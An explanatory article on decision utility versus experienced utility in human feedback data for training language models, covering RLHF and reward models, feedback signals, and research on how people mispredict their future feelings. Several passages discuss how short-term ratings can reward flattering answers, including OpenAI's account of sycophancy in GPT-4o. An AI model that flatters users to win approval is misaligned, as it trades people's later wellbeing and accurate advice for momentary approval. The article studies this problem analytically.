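# Decision Utility and Experienced Utility in Human Feedback Data

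## What are decision utility and experienced utility, and where do they appear in human feedback data?

Decision utility and experienced utility are two measures of how good an outcome is for a person. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and observers infer it from the person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to the person who experiences it. The two differ whenever someone enjoys what they chose more or less than their choice implied.

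The distinction comes from economics and psychology. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgements of their answers. People mostly judge an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it. Such a judgement is much like a choice, and it is an open question how well it matches the person's satisfaction once the answer has had its effect.

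### The kinds of utility

In 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists kept that meaning through the nineteenth century, then gradually came to define utility as whatever explains observed choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) sought to restore the older meaning, which they call experienced utility, alongside the newer one, decision utility. They describe two standard arguments for ignoring experienced utility. One is that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The other is that measurement is unnecessary because rational people who want to feel good will choose what makes them feel good, so their choices already contain all the information.

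Their best-known example, which they credit to the economist Paul Romer, goes against the second argument. A patient with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he does not care which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An economist who had only a record of his choices would conclude that the toasters serve him equally well. The case is extreme, but Kahneman and colleagues also report experiments in which people with normal memories chose to repeat the more painful of two episodes because they remembered it as milder.

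Most outcomes last longer than a moment, so experienced utility needs to be divided further. *Instant utility* is the pleasure or distress a person feels at a given moment. Researchers measure it by asking people to report it as they feel it; in one hospital study, patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. *Remembered utility* is a person's overall evaluation of an experience after it has ended. *Predicted utility* is a person's belief beforehand about the experienced utility an outcome will bring.

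*Total utility* differs from all of these in that nobody reports it. An analyst calculates it from the record of instant utility, by adding up the moments:

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here *u(t)* is instant utility at time *t*, *T* is the length of the experience, and *v* is a function that converts the reported levels into amounts that can be added, with a neutral feeling counting as zero. If the reports already use a scale with equal steps, *v* is unnecessary. A day with four pleasant hours at +2 and six tedious hours at −1 then has a total of 8 − 6 = +2.

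Kahneman and colleagues derive this rule from three axioms: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, raising the level of any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one stretch with a better one always raises the total, whatever comes before or after it. Order therefore does not matter, so a month that begins badly and ends well has the same total as the same month in reverse. Some people would deny that those two months are equally good, and Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with the rule's treatment of periods as separable and its neutrality about time.

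Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that only pleasure and pain matter. Their analysis covers cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", and they say that not every case is like this. The amount of pain is plainly relevant to a patient choosing between two ways of having the same examination. But if a writer asks for blunt criticism of a manuscript, how the criticism feels may be the wrong measure. So a gap between what people choose and what they later feel does not by itself prove that the choice was a mistake.

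### From two answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It starts from a model that can only continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows with a real example that such a model, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", may supply the name and then continue with unrelated scraps of web pages. Developers first train the model on sample questions and answers until it replies in the right form, and then use human preferences to train it further.

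*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and each pair records which answer ranked higher. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time.

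These choices then serve to fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ about 2.72, so the probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person chose, so less likely choices get larger penalties. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty over all the pairs.

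The last step changes the language model itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely in small steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that chosen answers gain probability relative to rejected ones. Both methods optimise the same objective, and in both the reward target is whatever led people to choose one answer over another.

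RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's pretraining on web text. Lambert explains that developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, and use other AI models for many of the judgements that people once gave. But no program can check whether somebody should take a job, so preferences have to stand in for correctness on questions like this.

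### Other signals

Pairwise choice is the most common format. Lambert also describes interfaces that ask raters to score a single answer from 1 to 5, and others that ask how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Developers usually reduce these responses to a winner and a loser before training. Deployed chatbots usually collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI used this data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 model update. It also monitors thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small share of its users.

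Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a rarer signal, the heart that a user can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose hearts partly because it wanted a signal correlated with long-term satisfaction, and it tested this by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. With controls for first-day activity, such as the number of prompts, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, 7% lower.

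These are only modest correlations. Retention is also an imperfect measure of experienced utility, because coming back to a chatbot is itself a choice. It reflects decision utility a week or two later, and people do return to things that leave them no better off. Han and colleagues call their signals practical proxies and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

Other signals don't require users to rate anything. A developer can log how long somebody stays on a page, whether they close the tab, or whether they ask the same thing again. Such behaviour is hard to interpret, since a person may close a tab because the answer resolved their question or because it was useless. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Its method classifies each behaviour as evidence for or against satisfaction,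 then focuses on the behaviours that would most distort the predicted score if misinterpreted.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | Who gives it, and when | Closest kind of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between answers, paid rater | A stranger to the request, on reading | The rater's decision utility, resting on a guess about someone else's satisfaction |
| Choice between answers, user | The person who asked, on reading | Decision utility: pleasure of reading plus predicted utility of the result |
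| Thumbs, heart or stars | A small minority of users, usually on reading | The same mixture, without a rival answer |
| Return visits | The user, days or weeks later | Decision utility for the product as a whole |
| Reports of feeling during the outcome | The user, repeatedly | Instant utility |
| Rating after the outcome | The user, looking back | Remembered utility, mixed with a verdict on the answer |

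The first two rows produce data that look identical, so the difference between them is easy to miss. A paid rater did not ask the question and will not live with the result. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors did not write the prompts and so could misread what the user meant. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, they told contractors to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help with the task. To answer, a contractor has to imagine being the user and then imagine being satisfied with an output.

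The same team at first asked contractors to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They found that this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text, so they replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contains violent content. The change was sensible for data quality, but it also removed a question that was directly about later consequences.

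A user who rates an answer to their own question knows far more about what is at stake, but the rating mixes how pleasant the answer was to read with how well the user expects matters to turn out. Hearts seem to reflect the pleasure more. Han and colleagues found them clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Users often gave them as a warm way to end a chat. The reward model they trained on hearts also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom react warmly to being refused.

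A reward model cannot separate the two components of this mixture. Suppose that a user's liking for an answer is the sum of the two. An answer worth 2 for the reading and 0 for the expected result gets the same score as one worth 0 for the reading and 2 for the expected result, so a model in training can gain by improving either. Lambert describes the general problem as the compression of many dimensions of preference into one number. The datasets contain little that would help undo this compression. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analyst typically has the prompt, the answers, the choice and often a timestamp, but not context such as what the rater had just seen, how long they had been working or when they last took a break.

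Scores fitted to pairwise choices also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to both scores in the worked example leaves the probability at 73%. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero by convention, so they shifted the scores to make answers written by their contractors average 0. Experienced utility has a natural zero, the feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and total utility depends on it. Even a reward model that predicted every choice would therefore not show whether the chosen answer left anyone better off than no answer.

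### One request, from reading to outcome

A hospital pharmacist has a job offer from a larger hospital an hour away and asks a chatbot whether to accept. The chatbot shows her two answers. Answer A congratulates her, says the offer reflects her talent and recommends taking it. Answer B works out how much of the pay rise the commute will use up and suggests asking about night shifts before she decides.

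She enjoys reading A and finds reading B slightly deflating. If the chatbot asked her at that moment how she felt, her reply would measure the instant utility of reading. If it asked how satisfied she expects to be in a month after following each answer, her reply would measure predicted utility. In practice it asks neither question. She clicks on A, which reveals her decision utility for A over B, and ordinary RLHF records nothing more.

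Two days later she accepts the new job. This second choice shows that the new job has higher decision utility for her than the old one. It need not match her click, because she could enjoy A and still do what B suggested.

During the following month, a researcher could prompt her by phone at random times to report how she feels. Kahneman and colleagues describe an older version of this technique that uses a beeper. Each report measures instant utility, and the sum over the month estimates total utility. At the end of the month, she can say how the month was on the whole, which gives remembered utility. She can also rate A and B again. This is a *hindsight rating*, a score given after the rater has learned the outcome.

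Remembered utility and the hindsight rating are closely related, but the first is her evaluation of the month and the second is her evaluation of the advice. She may have had a miserable month and still consider the advice sound, because the trouble came from a manager who arrived after she did, or she may have had a good month despite poor advice. No measurement of her alone can show what difference the answer made, because she never lives through the month she would have had in her old job. To measure that difference, a researcher would have to give different answers at random to many people in similar positions and compare how they fared.

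### Why early and late judgements may differ

Suppose that the pharmacist preferred A on the day and gives it a poor mark a month later. There are four quite different explanations.

She may have lacked a fact. Perhaps the new hospital expects two weeks of nights in every six, and A didn't mention it. She could judge her own feelings well enough, and would have marked A down at once if she had known about the nights. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), people gave a model trained on immediate feedback an average satisfaction score of 3.74 at first and 2.65 in hindsight. They received new information between the two ratings, so missing facts are the obvious candidate to explain much of the fall. Researchers can test for this cause by giving raters the fact when they read the response and checking whether the rating changes. However, nobody can know some facts on the day, and marking a response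 down for failing to foresee them would penalise good advice.

She may instead have known everything relevant and misjudged how it would feel. For example, she may have known that the drive took an hour, pictured it as time for podcasts, and come to dread it. Kahneman and colleagues cite several findings that people predict their own enjoyment poorly. To detect her error, someone would have to record her prediction beforehand and compare it with her reports during the month.

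The pharmacist's tastes may have changed. People learn to like coffee and chilli peppers, and after a month among ambitious colleagues she might want a career she had not wanted before, or find A's flattery cloying. If so, neither judgement need be mistaken, since each fitted her tastes at the time. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for a given action in a given situation, while human preferences drift. The line between this case and the previous one is not sharp, because a person who fails to foresee a change in her tastes has also mispredicted her feelings. The difference is that here her forecast would have been right if her tastes had stayed the same.

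Finally, the late judgement may be the faulty one. If the last week was dreadful, she may remember the three good weeks before it as worse than they were. The patient with the toasters is the extreme case. If we ask him each evening to rate that morning's toaster, he will give both toasters the same rating, although one of them hurt him. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if the rater has forgotten it, and the only remedy is to ask during the experience.

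With paid raters, there is a further gap between the rater and the user, which would remain even if the rater had all the facts and predicted their own feelings perfectly. A contractor who loves driving could correctly judge which answer would suit them better and still choose the wrong one for the pharmacist.

A favourable rating followed by an unfavourable one is compatible with all of these explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that in updating the model it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. That could mean that users learned things they had not known, that they had been wrong about what would keep pleasing them, or that they had grown tired of a manner they once liked. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

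## How accurately do people predict how they will feel later?

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. They have often tested it by comparing how people expected to feel with how they later felt, and the same comparison would be needed to show that the pharmacist misjudged her own feelings. The error psychologists report most often is the *impact bias*, which means overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

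The experiments were about elections, exams, rejections and football, and none involved AI. They are relevant to human feedback because people who rate advice when they read it are partly predicting how they will feel about it later.

Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, concludes from a review of the research that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. They make mistakes about how intense the feeling will be and how long it will last. In one study Coleman describes, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, but after the operation they put the gain at 15.

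### Tenure, elections and football

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) surveyed academics at the University of Texas about tenure decisions, which grant or deny assistant professors a permanent post. Thirty-three assistant professors who had not yet faced the decision predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after each outcome. Another 67 people who had faced it in the previous ten years, of whom 47 got tenure and 20 did not, reported how happy they actually were.

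For the first five years after the decision, the assistant professors predicted an average of 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. People who had been through the decision reported 5.24 and 4.71, a much smaller gap that could easily have arisen by chance. The predictions for the following five years were about right.

The tenure study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Only seven respondents had failed to get tenure in the previous five years. The study also compared one group's predictions with a different group's reports. People who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have been people who minded it less.

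The same team therefore followed one group of people through an election whose result they could not control. An experimenter questioned 57 voters as they left a polling station during the 1994 race for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but they actually rated it 5.33 when that month had passed. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, were about as happy as they had expected to be.

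People can also overestimate how happy a good event will make them. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 27 football fans at the University of Virginia to predict their happiness after a game two months away. Virginia won, and fans who had made their predictions in the ordinary way had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual level on a nine-point scale, but the day after the game they were 0.14 points below it.

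In a larger study, the same researchers had 263 fans at two universities rate their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays during the season. The fans were no happier when their team had won the previous Saturday than when it had lost. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

### Focalism

That last number is evidence for the first proposed cause, *focalism*, which is the tendency to think about the event and ignore the rest of life. A fan who imagines the Monday after a defeat thinks about the defeat and leaves out the lecture, the laundry and the dinner with friends that will take up most of the day.

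Wilson and colleagues tested this idea by having about half of the fans think about the rest of their day before predicting their happiness. These fans filled in a "diary" for a date just after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, eating and seeing friends. In the group of 27, fans who had filled in the diary predicted a rise of only 0.08 points after a win and reported a fall of 0.54. Their average error was 0.62 points, compared with 1.57 for the others. With so few people, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.10).

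An earlier study with 88 fans did not measure actual happiness, but it found that the diary lowered people's estimates of how much they would think about the game in the following days. Those estimates statistically accounted for part of the diary's effect on predicted happiness.

Focalism also distorts judgements about other people's lives. Coleman describes a study in which residents of California and the American Midwest reported almost identical satisfaction with life, but both groups guessed that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied on an 11-point scale. Californians did like their weather more, but it mattered less to their satisfaction with life than people supposed.

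### Immune neglect

After a setback, people find reasons why it was unfair, unimportant, or for the best. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system, and *immune neglect* is the failure to foresee how well they will work. Among the Texas voters, for example, Richards's supporters rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 before the election for how good a governor he would be, and expected to think the same a month after he won. By then they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the change.

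A laboratory experiment isolated the cause better. Ninety-one female students applied for a $25 job trying out products. Half learned that a single business student would decide, using questions with little relevance to the job. The others learned that three business students would decide, would ask relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently thought her unsuitable. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

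An unfair rejection is much easier to dismiss than a fair one, but applicants did not take this into account. They predicted that ten minutes after a rejection, their happiness would be about 2 points lower on a ten-point scale under either procedure. It fell by 1.26 points after the fair decision and not at all after the unfair one. Focalism is unlikely to explain the overestimate, since the applicants spent the ten minutes alone waiting for a questionnaire and had little else to think about.

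Immune neglect should affect only predictions about bad events, because people do not try to talk themselves out of feeling good. In the three field studies by Gilbert and colleagues, the average error was much larger for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) than for good ones (0.02 to 0.12). But this difference might also arise because bad events seem more extreme to begin with. The football results show that people also overestimate happiness, so immune neglect cannot be the only cause of these errors.

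### Projection bias

Both of these explanations concern events, but people also have to predict how their tastes will change. Their typical mistake is *projection bias*, which means assuming that their future tastes will resemble their present ones more than they will. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) describe the easiest way to predict a future preference, which is to start with what one wants now and adjust for expected changes in circumstances. This works well if tastes are stable, but badly if the adjustment is too small.

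Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin expressed the idea as a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the utility that a person gets from *c* when in state *s*, where the state could be hunger, tiredness or being used to something. A person now in state *s* who will later be in state *s′* predicts

$$\tilde{u}(c, s' \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s') + \alpha\,u(c, s)$$

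The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person assumes that their tastes will not change. Subtracting *u*(*c*, *s*) from both sides shows that the predicted change is the true change multiplied by (1 − α). So people foresee the direction of the change in their tastes but underestimate its size.

Suppose that a winter day in a cold city is worth −4 to a newcomer and −1 to someone used to it. A newcomer with an α of 0.5 predicts that winter days in later years will be worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.5. She knows that she will adapt, but still expects future winters to be more than twice as bad as they will be. Projection bias can therefore produce an impact bias, because people who underestimate how far they will adapt to a change overestimate its lasting effect.

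Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, studied whether people can foresee such changes. Participants predicted how their liking for a food such as ice cream would change if they ate it every day for about a week, and then ate it and rated it. Their predicted changes had little or no correlation with the changes they reported. This result is worse than the formula implies. If everyone had the same α below 1, people whose tastes changed more would also predict larger changes, and the correlation would be perfect. The participants seem not to have known in which direction their own tastes would change.

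Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot tell which cause is responsible. Coleman cites a study of people with kidney failure on haemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients' average mood was 0.7 and healthy people's was 0.8. The healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and the patients predicted that theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy. A healthy person who imagines dialysis may picture little besides the treatment, may not foresee how well they would cope, and may be judging by their current tastes, which have not adapted to dialysis.

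### Did people misunderstand the question?

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people interpret the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined losing an election takes the first to mean "how happy will you be about the election?" They then predict their feelings about the election but report their general happiness, so their prediction looks wrong when the two are compared.

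Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They said that failing to realise the event will be off your mind by the time somebody asks how you feel is a real error, called focalism. Levine and colleagues reply that people who make that error understand the question and answer it wrongly, whereas the people they are describing answer a different question.

They tested the idea on 394 American students, mostly women, before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Predictions were nearly the same whether the question was about happiness in general or happiness about Obama's victory, but their accuracy depended on which question was asked after the election. When students were asked about their happiness in general, supporters of both candidates had overestimated their reactions, McCain's supporters by a great deal. When they were asked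 about the victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

Two more studies looked at how people understand the question. Of 99 students who answered the general version about a future election, between 75% and 81% said afterwards that they had understood it to be about the election. The answer options may have biased them slightly toward saying so, because the election-related options shared more words with the question.

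The other study clarified the question without mentioning the rest of life. Students predicted how happy they would be in general in the week after getting an exam grade. Some first predicted how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Having already answered a question about the grade, they were unlikely to think the general question meant the same thing. Among students whose grade was lower than they expected, the extra questions reduced the average error by about two thirds, from 1.94 points on a nine-point scale to 0.63. The remaining error was still statistically significant.

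Levine and colleagues combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured the prediction error with Hedges's *g*, the difference between predicted and reported feelings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a positive figure means people overestimated their later feelings. The overall figure was 0.55, but it varied greatly depending on which question people were later asked and when.

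In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that this analysis left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. They recalculated two of the four figures. The right-hand column gives their results as reported in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013).

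| Question about actual feelings | Original estimate (*g*) | Recalculated estimate (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies |

The two recalculated rows include only seven studies each, so a few coding decisions can change them substantially. One disputed study was about students' feelings toward a spring holiday. Wilson and Gilbert coded the holiday as a good event for students who predicted pleasant emotions and as a bad event for those who predicted unpleasant ones. Levine and colleagues object that Wilson and Gilbert did this for no other study, and that applying the rule consistently would reverse the impact bias in some of Wilson and Gilbert's best-known experiments.

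The two sides also disagree about what counts as a delay. In one of the 1998 experiments, people read a newspaper story about a child's death, answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and then said how they felt. Levine and colleagues classified this as a delayed report. Wilson and Gilbert thought this absurd because the readers must still have had the story in mind. In response, Levine's team ran a new version, in which people who had seen only a summary predicted a distress level of 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the full story reported 4.33 immediately, 3.41 after the two filler questions, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video.

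The filler questions did change the answers, which is good support for the coding but weaker support for the broader claim that people know their own feelings. If distress at a child's death fades that much in two minutes, and people don't allow for this when they predict it, they are wrong about how long the distress lasts even if they are right about how it first feels.

The classification also looks doubtful for the job experiment. Levine and colleagues list it as delayed, but applicants rated their happiness in a short questionnaire right after reading the rejection letter. Those who had made predictions had expected their happiness to fall immediately by 2.1 points, but they reported falls of 0.4 to 0.7 points. They could not yet have forgotten the rejection when they gave these ratings.

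Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might cause the misunderstanding, because people who expect an event to matter greatly focus on it and so assume the question is about it. Levine and colleagues checked their data and found that students who rated the election as more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question. The two extra questions in the exam study also did not make students expect to think less about their grade.

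The best-supported finding from Levine's team is that the wording and timing of the later question matter. Even with Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the error is larger when people are asked about their general happiness after a delay than when they are asked about their feelings about an event immediately afterwards. Clarifying the question reduced the impact bias in general happiness but did not remove it, and Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how often they will think about an event and how long it will affect them. How well people predict the intensity of their feelings about a particular event is unsettled. The election and exam studies suggest that they predict it well, but the pooled estimates range from no error to a medium-sized one.

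Levine and colleagues argue that it matters how accurately people predict their feelings about particular events, not only their general happiness. They mention a study that tracked people's emotions with electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, people's everyday emotions were no different from before. But when researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger, which a measure of general happiness would have missed.

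Coleman, by contrast, argues that researchers measuring how much a charity programme improves lives should ask recipients about their lives as a whole. Asking how they feel about the programme may inflate its apparent benefit.

The same choice arises with a chatbot's advice. A hindsight rating is about the answer alone, like the question about Obama's victory, while the total utility of the pharmacist's month resembles the question about happiness in general. If the analogy holds, she might predict quite well how she will feel about the advice whenever it comes to mind, and still overestimate its effect on her month. Misjudged feelings would then explain little of a fall in satisfaction like the one in *RLHS*.

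### Wrong on average, right in order

All the figures so far measure average error, but a person can be wrong about the level of every feeling and still rank them correctly. Suppose a man predicts a happiness of 9 after a promotion, 7 after a weekend away and 2 after a parking fine, and the true figures are 6.5, 6 and 5. He has exaggerated the effect of all three, but he is still right to prefer the promotion to the weekend and the weekend to the fine.

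Researchers often check the ordering by correlating predicted and reported feelings, a measure that is unaffected if everyone exaggerates to the same degree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes a reanalysis by the psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling, who concluded that people are better at this than the literature had suggested. According to Levine and colleagues, the average correlation across the 16 studies in the reanalysis was 0.28. That is clearly above zero, but predictions accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how people later felt.

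Levine and colleagues found a far higher correlation, 0.89, when they asked people about Obama's victory itself. Much of this must come from combining the supporters of both candidates, because anybody who knew which side they were on could predict roughly how they would feel. In the exam study, the correlation for feelings about the grade was only 0.31, even though the average predictions were almost exactly right. Students whose grade was lower than they expected had predicted 4.34 and reported 4.04. The correlation may be low partly because students made a single prediction for any disappointing grade, whether they narrowly missed the grade they expected or failed the exam.

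These correlations also compare different people. They show whether someone who expects to suffer more than her classmates actually does. To choose between two options, a person has to predict which one would make them feel better, and someone could be good at one kind of prediction and bad at the other.

Prediction errors can change the order of the options if they affect one option more than another, but not if they exaggerate every feeling by the same factor. For example, applicants in the job experiment predicted that the two kinds of rejection would feel the same, but ten minutes later only one of them hurt.

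## Which prediction errors would change a rater's choice between two answers?

A short formula shows which forecasting errors can reverse a rater's choice. It is a simplification for explanation, not an established model of how raters think.

Let *U<sub>i</sub>* be the later utility of answer *i*, meaning how satisfied the person will be once it has had its effect. The rater's forecast of that utility is

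$$F_i = a + bU_i + d_i$$

Here *a* is general optimism or pessimism, which moves every forecast by the same amount. The factor *b* stretches the differences between answers if it is above 1 and shrinks them if it is between 0 and 1. The term *d<sub>i</sub>* is an error specific to one answer.

Suppose that raters choose according to their forecasts, so that forecasts take the place of scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

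$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(F_1-F_2)}}, \qquad F_1-F_2 = b(U_1-U_2)+(d_1-d_2)$$

The optimism term *a* is in both forecasts, so it cancels. A positive *b* can widen or narrow the gap between the answers but cannot change its sign. *d* also cancels if it is the same for both answers. The worse answer becomes more likely to be chosen only if the difference in *d* favours it by more than *b* times the true difference in utility.

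Take a candid answer with a later utility of 6 and a flattering one with a later utility of 4.

| Errors in the forecasts | Forecast, candid | Forecast, flattering | Chance of choosing the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| Optimism (*a* = 3) | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| Exaggeration (*b* = 1.5) | 9 | 6 | 95% |
| Exaggeration, and both answers overrated by 4 | 13 | 10 | 95% |
| Exaggeration, and only the flattering answer overrated by 4 | 9 | 10 | 27% |

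Exaggeration helps in this example because a wider gap between the forecasts makes a slip less likely. The error of 4 in favour of flattery reverses the choice because it is larger than 1.5 × 2 = 3. Underrating the candid answer by 4 would have had the same effect, so we cannot tell from a record of choices which mistake the raters made.

The error also has to be systematic to mislead a large group of raters. If half of them overrated the flattering answer by 4 and the other half underrated it by 4, the data would be noisier, but about 63% of all choices would still correctly favor the candid answer.

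The formula leaves out the pleasure of reading and uneven exaggeration, either of which can have the same effect as a difference in *d*. A rater may choose an answer because it is more pleasant to read, even if they have predicted the future perfectly. They may also exaggerate more for one answer than for the other, for example when immune neglect makes them exaggerate more for an answer that leads to a disappointment.

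### When optimism and exaggeration matter

Optimism no longer cancels out when people score answers one at a time. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2010) found that students at Bocconi University in Milan rated their teachers lower on cold and rainy days. In the formula, bad weather lowers *a*. Someone comparing two answers on a rainy afternoon will think a little less of both, but an answer given a star rating in the rain is at a disadvantage against one rated in sunshine.

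By itself, the fall in average satisfaction in *RLHS* also shows only that people had been too optimistic, not that they would have chosen different answers, because the fall could be entirely due to *a*. Their choices would change only if satisfaction fell further for some answers than for others.

Comparisons across requests have a similar problem. Suppose people are realistic about recipes but too optimistic by 2 points about career advice. A recipe with a later utility of 6 gets a forecast of 6, while career advice with a later utility of 5 gets a forecast of 7. A developer who compared average scores would conclude that the model was better at career advice than at recipes.

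Differences in *b* between requests also matter. If raters exaggerate three times as much about careers as about recipes, a reward model fitted to their choices will learn score gaps three times as wide for equally important differences. Training would then give more weight to career answers than their effect on people justifies.

### Comparing answers side by side

Comparing two answers side by side could itself cause a prediction error that favours one of them. People usually choose by comparing options, but then experience only the one they chose. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that the comparison makes differences of degree look more important than they will feel, an error it calls the distinction bias.

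In their first experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each saw only one figure and said how happy they would be with it.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures shown | Happiness, one figure shown |
|---|---|---|
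| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one sales figure were delighted to have sold any books, and the number hardly mattered. Those who saw all four figures expected selling 240 books to make them far happier than selling 80. Hsee and Zhang's explanation is that people who see a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. The students who compared the figures did not overestimate the difference between selling no books and selling 80, which is a difference between bad and good.

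An experiment with real experiences gave similar results. Students who compared four tasks expected to be happier after reading 25 positive words than after reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who read one of the lists were no happier after the longer one (6.27 against 6.69). Another group heard about only one task, and their predictions of how they would feel after it resembled the real experiences. So the error came from comparing the tasks, not from lack of experience with them.

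A comparison can lead to a bad choice only if each option is better in a different way. Hsee and Zhang set up such a choice in a study of 243 students in China. One option was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students were told to pick whichever option would make others happiest, knowing that those people would never hear of the alternative. A paid rater is in a similar position, comparing two answers for a user who will see only one.

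Of these students, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, people who received that option rated their experience at −0.71, and people who received the success and the smaller chocolate rated theirs at 2.41. Students who chose for themselves favoured the larger chocolate just as often, and those who picked it also ended up less happy than the minority who picked the smaller one.

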